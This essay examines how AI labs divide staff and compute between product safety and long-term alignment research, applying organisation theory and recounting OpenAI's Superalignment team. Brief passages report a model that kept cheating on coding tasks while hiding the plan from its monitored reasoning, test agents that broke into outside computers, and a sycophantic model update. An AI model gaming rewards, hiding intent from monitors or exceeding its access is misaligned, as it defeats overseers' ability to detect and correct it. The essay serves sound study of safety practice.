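# Running a New Alignment Team Alongside Product-Safety Work

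## The two kinds of safety work and what is known of how labs fund them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta, employ people to make those models safe. Much of this work is product safety, which concerns the models that customers use today. Staff test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, look for misuse and step in when something goes wrong. Long-term alignment research concerns models that nobody has built yet. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. It gets harder as systems grow more capable, because at some point people can no longer check the system's work unaided.

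OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do both product-safety work and long-term alignment research. There is good reason to keep the two in one company, because alignment researchers need the newest models and the companies have them. The worry is that a team set up for long-term research will end up working on product safety, because only product safety generates emergencies. Whether that happens depends on how a company divides its people and computing power, and outsiders can see very little of that.

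### What each kind of work produces

Product-safety work follows the release schedule. Product managers with a launch date, users and, increasingly, regulators want it. It produces test results, refusal training, incident reports and safety classifiers (small models that flag harmful text). A team can usually tell within weeks whether these worked by checking whether harmful answers have become rarer and whether jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, have stopped succeeding. OpenAI listed model testing first among ten safety practices it published in May 2024.

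Long-term alignment research has no such calendar. It is meant for whoever trains a much stronger model some years from now, and that person is not asking for anything yet. It produces papers, training methods, measurement tools and sometimes a well-supported warning. Its success is hard to measure because the models it is meant for do not exist yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, calls this an evidence dilemma, in which researchers have to prepare for severe harms before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. The press will report a product-safety team's failures, but an alignment team can fail for years without anyone noticing.

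A typical product-safety task began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they wrote. The request was simply to stop this behavior. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the earlier version, and any user could check the result by opening the app. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In its survey answers for the index, OpenAI later cited the episode as proof that it can roll back a model worldwide at short notice. It also said that it had worked the lessons of past incidents into its formal response plans.

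Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a person or a second model can read those steps for signs of cheating. Alignment researchers wanted to know whether a company should also penalise a model during training for the bad intentions it writes down. OpenAI researchers tried this on coding tasks and reported in March 2025 that, under heavy pressure of this kind, a model learned to keep cheating but leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Shah and colleagues warn more generally that a model trained against a monitor may hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

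The experiment led OpenAI to commit, in its documentation for GPT-5, to keeping its models' reasoning as readable as possible. The company later added readability tests to the safety documents for each release. In May 2026 it disclosed that chains of thought had accidentally been graded during the training of some released models, and said it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. This is OpenAI's own account, again from the Future of Life Institute's survey, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting a good outcome. Still, it shows how long such work can take to produce a benefit. Fourteen months passed between the experiment and the disclosure, no customer had complained, and the benefit, if it comes, will be that people can still detect a future model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning.

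### What they compete for

Both kinds of safety work need people who can train a large model, run experiments on it and work out why it behaves as it does. Such people are scarce, and every part of an AI company wants them. When a release goes wrong, an alignment researcher may well be the person best qualified to look at it. OpenAI wrote this kind of demand into its procedures early on. In the first version of its framework for catastrophic risks, it assigned its Preparedness team to call on other teams, including Superalignment, then its long-term alignment team, to help collect safety measures for Preparedness's reports.

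Alignment and product-safety teams also both want compute, the processor time needed to train, run and study models. Alignment experiments use a lot of it, since a finding about a small model may not carry over to a large one. Product safety uses a lot too, some of it continuously. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it checks its internal coding agents with a frontier-class reasoning model at maximum reasoning effort, which reads the full history of each conversation. A monitor like that needs compute for as long as the agents are in use, and the amount presumably grows with the number of agents.

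Some alignment research also requires access to unreleased models. Shah and colleagues recommend, on security grounds, that companies limit how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without anyone else's approval. This is sensible, but it can reduce the number of people able to do certain experiments. Outsiders cannot easily do those experiments instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reserves deeper access for a very limited number of partners who test models before release, and OpenAI reserves it for trusted third-party assessors. So if a lab's alignment researchers drop a question that requires an unreleased model, there may well be nobody else who can study it.

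Executives' attention is the least visible of these resources. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Senior management therefore has to consider every risky release, and has a deadline for doing so. A proposal to spend two years studying how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors has no deadline, so management can put it off without breaking any rule.

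Automating alignment research could change the balance between these resources, and companies increasingly hope to do it. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its projects, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress speeds up. If AI can do this research, skilled people become less of a bottleneck and compute becomes more of one, so a team with many staff but little compute would be weaker than its headcount suggests.

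### Where the line blurs

Catastrophic-risk evaluation is hard to place in either category. It tests whether a model could enable very large harms, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and OpenAI calls it preparedness. In 2023, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI had a Safety Systems team for current models, a Superalignment team for superhuman AI, and a Preparedness team alongside them. The work at first resembled research, and one question in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* that year was how dangerous frontier systems are. But release soon came to depend on the answer. OpenAI's current framework bars it from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, so evaluators are doing research under a launch deadline.

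The company's structure changed in the same direction. By December 2025, a job listing placed the head of preparedness inside Safety Systems, working across research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025). CTech reported that a restructuring in 2026 broke up the Preparedness team. Anyone counting safety staff has to decide how to classify these people. Counting them as long-term researchers can make a company look far-sighted when much of the work is release testing.

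Misalignment has also become a present-day problem. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, as distinct from misuse, in which a human user has bad intentions. A few years ago that definition applied mostly to hypothetical systems. In 2026, when AI agents under test at leading labs broke into outside organisations' computers, it began to apply to incidents that a company has to contain within days.

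OpenAI's rules, for example, turn research topics into deadlines. Once a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment in place before its own staff can use the model on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's examples of such safeguards: a second AI that supervises the agent, mandatory human approval of actions, faithful, readable reasoning, and logs that nobody can edit. Supervision by a second model and faithful reasoning are classic subjects of alignment research. An engineer who builds them for this quarter's model is doing alignment work, but may not have time to ask whether the result will still hold for a model that can outthink its supervisor. Near-term alignment work can thus displace long-term alignment work, and a headcount of "alignment researchers" would not show the change because both kinds of work go by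 the same name.

Methods can also move from alignment research to product safety as they mature. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, as alignment research in 2017. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute cited it to companies as an example of immediate product safety. Alignment researchers should want this, because a method can protect people only if those who train models adopt it.

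Some of the overlap between the two kinds of safety work is deliberate. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that a company could apply at short notice and that fit today's training process. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to future work. This is a reasoned choice by people who work for the company whose approach they describe. As a result, even a document about AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most mental tasks, covers the next few models more fully than what comes after them.

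### Crowding out and honest changes of priority

Crowding out happens when a team loses people, compute or purpose to more urgent work, although no one has decided that the team's own work matters less. Suppose a company lends four of its ten alignment researchers to a launch, the launch slips, and the next one begins before they return. By the end of the year the team has lost a large part of its capacity, though no manager ever concluded that alignment had become less important. If someone had weighed the two uses of those four people, chosen the launch and given reasons, that would be a change of priorities, and outsiders who thought it a bad one could argue with the reasons.

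Google DeepMind's mechanistic-interpretability team, which studies the internals of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs, changed direction openly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of more practical work, with proxy tasks to measure progress. It published its reasons, which included the field's failures as well as new opportunities. Nobody appears to have crowded the team out. The team members are employees, and a reader cannot know what pressure they were under, but they made an argument about the value of the work itself, which is the thing to look for when a team changes direction.

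Whether such moves are wise depends largely on how continuous AI progress will be. OpenAI says it used to think of AGI as a single transformative moment and now sees steady progress. Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, meaning that gradual increases in compute and effort do not produce large sudden jumps in capability. They conclude that researchers can test their approach on each generation of models and catch mistaken assumptions along the way. If this is right, a researcher who moves from a theoretical project to the misbehaviour of a current agent may learn more about future systems than before. The case for separate long-term work rests on the limits of what researchers can learn from current models. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, since they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. Continuity in their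 sense also does not limit how fast progress can be. If AI systems accelerate research, several generations could pass before a research programme produces a result, and a company that had put off the programme would have little chance to catch up.

A company can therefore have a legitimate reason to move staff to safety work on current models. The same reason is convenient for a company that wants to ship, so it matters whether anyone actually made the decision and wrote it down.

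### What outsiders can see

The best public attempt to separate the two kinds of work is a survey question from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. The institute asked nine companies to describe their technical safety teams, distinguish "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research", and give the approximate number of technical staff in each, counting every person once. Answers would have shown much of how labs divide their resources between the two.

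Five companies returned the survey. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, ranging from preparedness to work against scheming (a model's pursuit of hidden goals), but gave no numbers. Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams, also without numbers. Meta named a combined preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and a security team. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, reporting more than ten technical staff in a safety centre devoted to immediate product safety. The names are already out of date in at least one case, as CTech has since listed Johannes Heidecke, one of the two leaders OpenAI named, among the company's departures.

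A panel of seven outside experts also graded the companies for the index, using public documents and the survey answers. Anthropic received a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, which covers strategy and research for controlling future systems. OpenAI received a C and a D+, Google DeepMind received a C and a D, and the other six companies all failed on existential safety. The panel graded how adequate the work is, so the gap between the two grades does not necessarily reflect neglect. A company could spend heavily on a very hard problem and still deserve a D. The current-harms grade also covers privacy, watermarking and military contracts, which makes it a poor measure of product safety. The index also reflects the Institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it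 is safe. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

Published papers are easier to count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of company research published up to July 2025 that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks. The Future of Life Institute extended the list to the end of May 2026.

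| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 31 May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts distinguish companies with a research programme from companies without a visible one. They are much less useful for measuring the split between the two kinds of safety work. The list mixes papers on misuse with papers on misalignment, and includes tests for dangerous capabilities alongside interpretability. Each paper counts once, whether it took two people or forty. Companies also choose what to publish, and papers appear months after the work. OpenAI's count was highest in 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team, so the count gave no sign of trouble.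 The people compiling the list changed in mid-2025, which makes the most recent trend somewhat less certain.

Headcounts are rarer. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a live-blog entry on Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman over the future of OpenAI, gives a total from Zico Kolter's account of the company's safety groups. The total covers guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the policy team that writes the rules for model behaviour, and teams that focus on investigations. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, was speaking in a lawsuit about his own company's conduct, so he had good reason to count generously. The total isn't broken down by team, so the alignment team could be a tenth of it or half. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, and Kolter said that other teams now do some of that research, but how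 much is unclear.

Estimates for the whole field come from outside the labs and involve a good deal of guessing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that it guesses what fraction of staff at non-technical organisations work on AI safety, and that some of the guesses may be too high. One commenter objected that its lists included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an estimate may be of some use for measuring the field's growth, but it cannot show how one company divides its staff.

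The Future of Life Institute sets out the relevant duties under three new state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Some of these duties are already in force and others are still to come. Developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, publish material changes within 30 days with a justification, and issue transparency reports about their models. None of these duties concerns the number of people or the amount of compute behind the framework. Companies are writing longer documents in response. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements including the EU's AI Act, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework, and it notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Both documents give considerable detail about thresholds and procedures, which mostly govern the release and internal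 use of particular models.

More is publicly known about what labs give to outside safety research than about what they spend on their own. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, has announced $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" together, with at least the first $1 billion due within a year. The Foundation counts safety research as part of resilience but has not said how large a part. These grants support alignment research elsewhere, and a lab can make them while its internal team is short of processors.

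There is almost no public information on how much compute labs allocate to safety, though compute may be the resource that matters most. None of the index's 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or the compute it allocates to safety.

### Proposals for a fixed share

If outsiders can't see the split, one remedy is to set it in advance and make companies report on it. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed something similar in *Science* in May 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had already made a narrower pledge, promising its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023.

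The idea of a fixed share for safety work did not catch on. At the AI Seoul Summit, in the same week as the *Science* article, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI described as including a pledge to publish safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies promise what they will do when a model reaches some level of danger, but they don't commit to a safety budget. The state laws took the same approach. The Future of Life Institute cites Bengio and his co-authors on the need to plan for extreme risks, but it doesn't ask for a fixed share of anything in its main recommendations to the nine companies. The closest is its recommendation that xAI build a substantial safety team.

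Setting aside a third of the budget for "safety and ethics" would in any case have given long-term alignment research little protection. The category covers content filters, privacy, bias testing and fraud detection, which are worthwhile but are part of running a consumer product. A company could spend the full third on these and have no one working on how to control a system more capable than its makers. It could also reach the target by relabelling product work, since making a model more reliable arguably counts as safety work too. A useful rule would have to name long-term alignment research separately, specify whether the share is of staff, money or compute, and let someone outside the team's management check the figure.

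A voluntary budget share for safety would also have to last through a quarter of poor financial results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that the largest developers have weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Those commitments were public, and the companies' leaders had endorsed them. A budget share that no outsider can observe would probably be easier to abandon.

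## How urgent work displaces long-term research

Urgent work can crowd out long-term research without anyone deciding that it should, which gives outsiders less to criticise than when the largest developers chose to weaken their safety commitments. Organisation theorists described this problem in ordinary companies decades before anyone founded an AI lab, but they disagree about its cause. Some blame managers' limited attention, others blame how organisations learn or what they can measure, and a third group blames the extra work that neglect itself creates. The disagreement matters for alignment teams because each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the best-known model of the problem fits alignment research less well than it first appears to.

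### Attention, learning and measurement

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon proposed that routine work drives out planning. They called this a "Gresham's law" of planning, after the principle that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Simon returned to the idea in a 1993 essay, which Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning* reproduces at length. He argued that managers never have enough time for everything that might matter, and that they attend to short-term concerns first because those come with deadlines.

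Suppose the head of an alignment group starts Monday with a report of a new jailbreak, a question from the launch team and a draft plan for studying how people could supervise AI systems smarter than they are. She will probably take them in that order, and on any particular Monday she may be right to. March and Simon's law that routine drives out planning describes this pattern but doesn't quantify it, so nobody can use it to work out how much planning a company will lose, or why some companies keep long-range laboratories going for decades. The law's fame is not much evidence for it either. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019), a review in the *Journal of Management Studies*, reports that later scholars have used the book's ideas selectively.

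A company whose managers had unlimited attention could still underinvest in long-term research. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. Both draw on the same resources. Exploitation tends to bring benefits soon, and the people who did the work can see them. The benefits of exploration come late, if at all, and often go to somebody else. An organisation that does more of whatever has worked will therefore get better at exploitation and find less reason to explore. March thought this adaptation was likely to be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

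A product-safety team at an AI company can use its quick results to justify its next hire, while alignment researchers have nothing comparable to show. Each hiring decision can be sensible on the available evidence, but after ten of them the company has a large product-safety team and a small alignment team.

March supported his argument with simple formal models. In one, the members of an organisation and its shared code of beliefs learn from each other. If members adopt the code too quickly, the organisation ends up knowing less, because nobody holds a deviant belief long enough to correct the code. Critics have questioned how much this establishes. Kavanagh, in *Making, Breaking and Following Rules*, points out that the learning model is a computer simulation and criticises it by drawing on March's own years as a young dean at the University of California, Irvine. *Physics envy in organisation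 studies* is harsher, judging March's conclusions inconsistent with his own philosophical starting points, which leaves their implications uncertain. March's distinction between exploration and exploitation is also difficult to apply to safety work, because it does not match the distinction between long-term alignment research and product safety. Stopping a new kind of jailbreak can take real exploration, while the tenth paper to refine an established interpretability method is closer to exploitation.

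Economists start from pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks. In the simplest version there are two, and the employer can measure output on the first but not on the second. The employer pays a wage

w = s + a·y,

where s is a fixed salary, y is the measured output of the first task and a is the bonus rate. Suppose the employee is willing to do a reasonable day's work for the salary alone and does not mind which task it goes to. With a = 0, the employer can ask for some of each. With any a above zero, an hour on the first task earns more than an hour on the second, and the employee moves every hour to the first. An employer who needs both tasks may do best to pay no bonus at all. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain fixed wages even in jobs where good measures of output exist.

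They also concluded that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the tasks that are hard to measure into another. The employer can then offer strong rewards in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. Of these theories, this one supports a separate alignment team most directly. If one group handles both incident response and long-term research, and its managers reward fast incident response, the research will suffer even if every member of the group thinks the research is more important.

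The argument is weaker where people care about the work for its own sake, as many alignment researchers do. Still, promotion, prestige and access to compute can motivate people as a bonus would, and they may most affect the executive above both teams, whose record consists largely of launches. Trying to fix this by measuring the alignment team too can recreate the problem inside that team. If managers count papers, researchers have a reason to choose questions that will yield a paper by the next conference.

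### Firefighting

The theories so far describe a slow drift, but Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, offers a reason why one bad period can do lasting damage. By fire fighting he meant the unplanned use of engineers to fix problems that a company discovers late in a product's development. Everyone he cites agrees that it is harmful, yet companies keep doing it.

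Repenning's model company launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each, so it always has two under way. The younger product needs early work, such as finding out what customers want. Engineers can skip this work, but then they make more mistakes the following year, when they design and test the product. When there are too few engineers for both products, the one closer to launch gets them. Repenning took this rule from companies he and others had studied. A project manager at one of them explained that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

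Let f be the share of early tasks that the engineers completed last year. The chance that a design task goes wrong this year is

p = p₀ + p₁(1 − f),

where p₀ is the part of the error rate that no early work can remove and p₁ is the part that early work can remove. Engineers have to redo a failed task, and they may fail again, so D design tasks take about D/(1 − p) attempts. Whatever capacity is left goes to early work on the next product. If the engineers skip early work this year, they will have more to redo next year, and therefore even less time for early work.

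Repenning simulated a company whose workload rose by 20% for one year and then returned to normal. The company did less early work for a while and then recovered. When he raised the workload by 25% instead, the company never recovered, even after the extra work had gone. It settled into doing little early work and launching worse products. The outcome depends on whether early work falls below a tipping point. In his illustration, a company that completes 60% of its early work one year completes about 70% the next and almost 95% the year after, while one that completes 40% drops to about 25% and keeps falling.

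If C is the number of early tasks, a company can fall into the trap only when its yearly capacity is between C + D/(1 − p₀), which is enough to do everything properly, and D/(1 − p₀ − p₁), which is what the work takes when nobody does the early tasks. Spare capacity moves the tipping point further away, while a company running close to its limit can tip after a small shock. A company with enough engineers cannot tip at all, but it needs so many that it loses the savings early work was supposed to bring. There is also no trap if early work takes more labour than it saves. Repenning considered this the least interesting case, because studies of product development find that early work saves more labour than it takes, but it may be the relevant case for alignment research.

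Repenning thinks managers usually won't notice the trap and escape it, because the benefit of moving an engineer to the late project is immediate and easy to see, whereas the harm appears a year later in some other product. Managers also see engineers skipping the early work and conclude that they are undisciplined, so they demand more reports and set tougher targets, which adds to the load. Repenning and Sterman drew similar conclusions in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, a study of one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes. The delay between investing in improvement and seeing the reward was critical in that case.

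Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked the wider question of why companies have more and more tools for improving their operations but mostly fail to get significant results from them. Their answer is now known as the capability trap. According to *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, pressure for short-run performance makes people work harder and neglect maintenance, improvement and learning. Performance then falls, which raises the pressure further. The abstract extends the idea from factories to the collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge and to American health care, which suggests that the pattern is either very common or easy to find once one looks for it.

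Repenning's evidence is interviews and a simulation whose parameters he chose, so his 20% and 25% figures don't establish thresholds for real companies. He also assumed that launch dates are fixed and that the only resource is engineering hours, which managers can move freely between tasks. But AI companies can postpone a release, and an interpretability researcher may be of little use in an incident. Compute fits the assumption of free movement better, because reassigning a processor doesn't require retraining anyone.

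### A simplified version for a safety group

A smaller model makes it easier to see what the argument requires. It is a simplification made for illustration here, with invented numbers, and is not Repenning's. Take a group of N people who do both urgent safety work and research. Urgent work normally occupies D₀ of them, and the rest do research. A person-quarter is one person's work for three months. Suppose that each person-quarter of research the group misses creates b person-quarters of additional urgent work in the next quarter. If x is the urgent load above the normal level, then

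x(t+1) = b·x(t).

Let N = 20 and D₀ = 8, so 12 people normally do research. An incident in the first quarter adds 4 person-quarters of urgent work, and no others follow. The urgent load then changes as follows.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| b = 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| b = 1.25 | 12 | 13 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 20 |

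After the single incident, the group loses some research and recovers if b = 0.5, but if b = 1.25, urgent work takes up all 20 people in the sixth quarter and research ends. The threshold is b = 1, where an hour of research saves exactly an hour of urgent work in the following quarter.

Unlike in Repenning's result, the size of the shock here doesn't affect whether the group recovers. Adding some slack restores the tipping point. Suppose the group plans research for 11 people instead of 12 and keeps one person free, so that the first person-quarter of any additional load takes no time from research. Then x(t+1) = b·(x(t) − 1) whenever x is above 1, and with b = 1.25 the tipping point is an additional load of 5. The group now recovers from the shock of 4 over about two years, but after a shock of 6 the additional load would still keep growing. Keeping one person free looks wasteful in a normal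 quarter, and a manager under pressure to use everyone fully will be tempted to assign that person other work.

### Does alignment research fit?

For long-term alignment research, b is probably close to zero, because dropping a project on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors will not cause more jailbreaks next quarter. The model then gives the top row of the table, where the load goes straight back to 8, the researchers return, and the system does not tip. This is also the case in which Repenning found no trap, because this research takes more labour than it saves, at least over any period a product team would plan for.

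The recovery depends on there being only one incident. If a new emergency of the same size arrives every quarter and b = 0, the load stays at 12 indefinitely and the group loses 4 of its 12 person-quarters of research each time, a third of its research programme. (With b = 0.5, the load would climb to 16 and the group would lose two-thirds.) No quarter is worse than the one before, so nobody has an occasion to raise the alarm. An alignment team is more likely to face this steady loss than the collapse in the bottom row.

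A low b also means the company gets no warning. Repenning's engineers at least suffer for the early work they skipped, even if their managers misread the cause. When an AI company skips alignment research, the consequences may appear years later, when it has trained a model that it cannot adequately supervise, or they may never appear, because another lab solves the problem or it turns out easier than researchers feared. If things do go badly, the harm may not be extra work for the safety group, so person-quarters are the wrong unit for it. Repenning doubted that managers could learn from consequences that arrive one product generation late, and they are much less likely to learn from consequences that arrive after they have changed jobs.

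Some alignment work can reduce later urgent work. Better ways of catching a coding agent that cheats, for example, could well reduce the number of incidents in the next quarter. A manager who had read Repenning would see good reason to protect that work but no particular reason to protect the rest. Alignment researchers therefore take a risk when they defend their work by arguing that firefighting displaces it. Their managers may accept the argument and ask which projects will reduce the urgent load, and the team will then move toward those projects. It will keep its people and compute but do less of the long-term research it was created to do.

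Product-safety staff may still draw an alignment team into the trap. They have preventive work of their own, such as automating their tests and fixing the causes of recurring incidents, which is close to what Repenning had in mind. If they fall behind on it, they will have more emergencies and will ask the alignment team for help more often. A company that wants to protect its long-term research might therefore benefit from hiring more product-safety staff.

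A damaged reputation could also create a vicious circle, even if urgent work doesn't increase. A team that has lent out a third of its people publishes less. Executives who see only the output may judge the team weak, as Repenning's managers judged their engineers, and give it less compute next time. This is a guess by analogy, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in an AI lab. But it requires no assumption about b, so it is more plausible for alignment research than the vicious circle in the table.

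### The opposite risk: a team that nobody listens to

If urgent work keeps pulling researchers away, a company can set up a separate unit that has none. Simon called this the obvious remedy but gave two reasons why it often fails. First, senior management and other divisions ask good planners for advice, and the planners have to be very strong-minded to refuse. The more useful an alignment team's members are, the more often people will ask for their help. Second, the more tightly a company seals its planners off from daily affairs, the less their plans influence what the company does, because colleagues who took no part in the planning find the plans hard to understand and accept.

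For an alignment team, the second failure would be one of research transfer, in which the people who train and release models do not adopt its methods. Adopting a method usually burdens them in some way, perhaps with extra compute or a delay. They are more likely to accept that burden if they helped shape the method and know which problem it solves. A sealed-off team also loses track of how the company currently trains its models, and can spend a year on a weakness that the training staff have already removed. It may publish excellent papers throughout, yet the models the company eventually releases could be the same as if urgent work had consumed the team.

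Simon pointed to Japanese manufacturers, whose production engineers helped design new products almost from the start. This got products into production faster, though he acknowledged that it drew some of the designers' attention to manufacturing problems. For planning units, he recommended a balance that top managers take care to maintain, and some rotation of staff between planning and operations. In the excerpt Farnam Street published, he does not say how much rotation is too much. In an AI lab, rotation also looks much like a staff loan, and the difference is whether someone sets the return date in advance.

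*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) provides some evidence on which structures work. It examines 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries, grouping them by structure and recording whether each reached its goals.

| Structure | Where the project sat | Attempts | Reached their goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional design | Inside the regular departments and management | 7 | 25% |
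| Cross-functional team | Inside the organisation, outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | Outside both | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous organisation | Separate unit, integrated into senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

An ambidextrous organisation, in their sense, gives the new unit its own staff, processes and culture but ties its leaders closely to the company's senior executives. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to luck. Eight attempts switched to the ambidextrous form partway through, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. The existing businesses nearly always held steady or improved alongside an ambidextrous unit.

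*USA Today*'s online news service shows how isolation can hurt a new unit. The newspaper set it up in 1995 on a separate floor, with outside staff and freedom to run itself. By the end of the decade it made a small profit but was growing slowly, short of cash and losing talented people. Its head, Lorraine Cichowski, had a seat on the executive team, but this did not protect the service, because the other executives saw it as a competitor and had little reason to help. She wanted to separate completely, but the publisher, Tom Curley, chose to integrate the units' leadership more closely. He replaced her and dismissed 40% of his executive team. The unit heads began to meet every day, and executives received a common bonus tied to growth across print, online and television, which gave them a reason to cooperate. The units stayed physically separate.

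In 1991 Glenn Bradley, president of the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision, cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and reserved the whole corporate research budget for six breakthrough projects. He put one executive in charge of all six to settle their conflicts with the older business, and asked some of the managers who resisted to leave. The company's sales more than tripled in ten years.

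The study has serious weaknesses as evidence about safety teams. O'Reilly and Tushman did not assign structures at random, and executives may have given the best one to the projects they already believed in. Results from companies that switched structures do not settle whether the structure made the difference, because companies that change their structure tend to change other things too, as Curley did. The reporting is also imprecise in places. A quarter of seven attempts is not a whole number, and an attempt could count as successful if it either produced commercial results or led the company to apply what it had learned. O'Reilly and Tushman were also recommending the structure that came out best, and Tushman is a director of a consulting firm that specialises in innovation and change.

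The study reports one exception to its main finding. Ordinary departments did as well as separate units when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. If that also holds for AI labs, a lab may not need a separate team for alignment methods that only replace a step in today's training. The case for separation would be strongest for research that has no place in the current process yet.

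The larger difficulty is that the successful units were new businesses that expected to have customers, and once they earned money, their colleagues had reason to support them. An alignment team may never earn anything, and its most valuable result could be a finding that delays a launch. Curley won his executives' cooperation by paying them all for growth. If an AI company did the same, it would be paying its alignment leaders to help with the next release.

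## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up an alignment team, which it dissolved ten months later. The team had much of what O'Reilly and Tushman recommend for a new unit. It had its own staff and purpose, and one of its two leaders sat on the company's board. OpenAI also publicly promised compute for the team's subject, a commitment few research groups have.

### The launch

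OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on 5 July. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. They added in a footnote that this would include convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that they had succeeded.

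The team planned to build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. This required a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, and the team intended to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. The team would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internals. It also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to check whether its methods detected them. All of this involves training and running large models, so a team without enough compute could not carry out the plan, however skilled its members were.

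OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike said this was not a small amount, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, so OpenAI's long-term alignment work now depended largely on a single group. In the announcement, OpenAI described this work as an addition to its existing work to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Outsiders have since tried to draw much the same line between long-term alignment research and product safety.

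### What the team published

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023. Nobody can yet practise supervising a superintelligent system, so the researchers had a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They trained the stronger model on examples the weaker model had labelled, mistakes included, and the stronger model often outperformed the weaker one. If the same holds when humans provide the labels, people may be able to get good work out of a system whose answers they cannot fully check.

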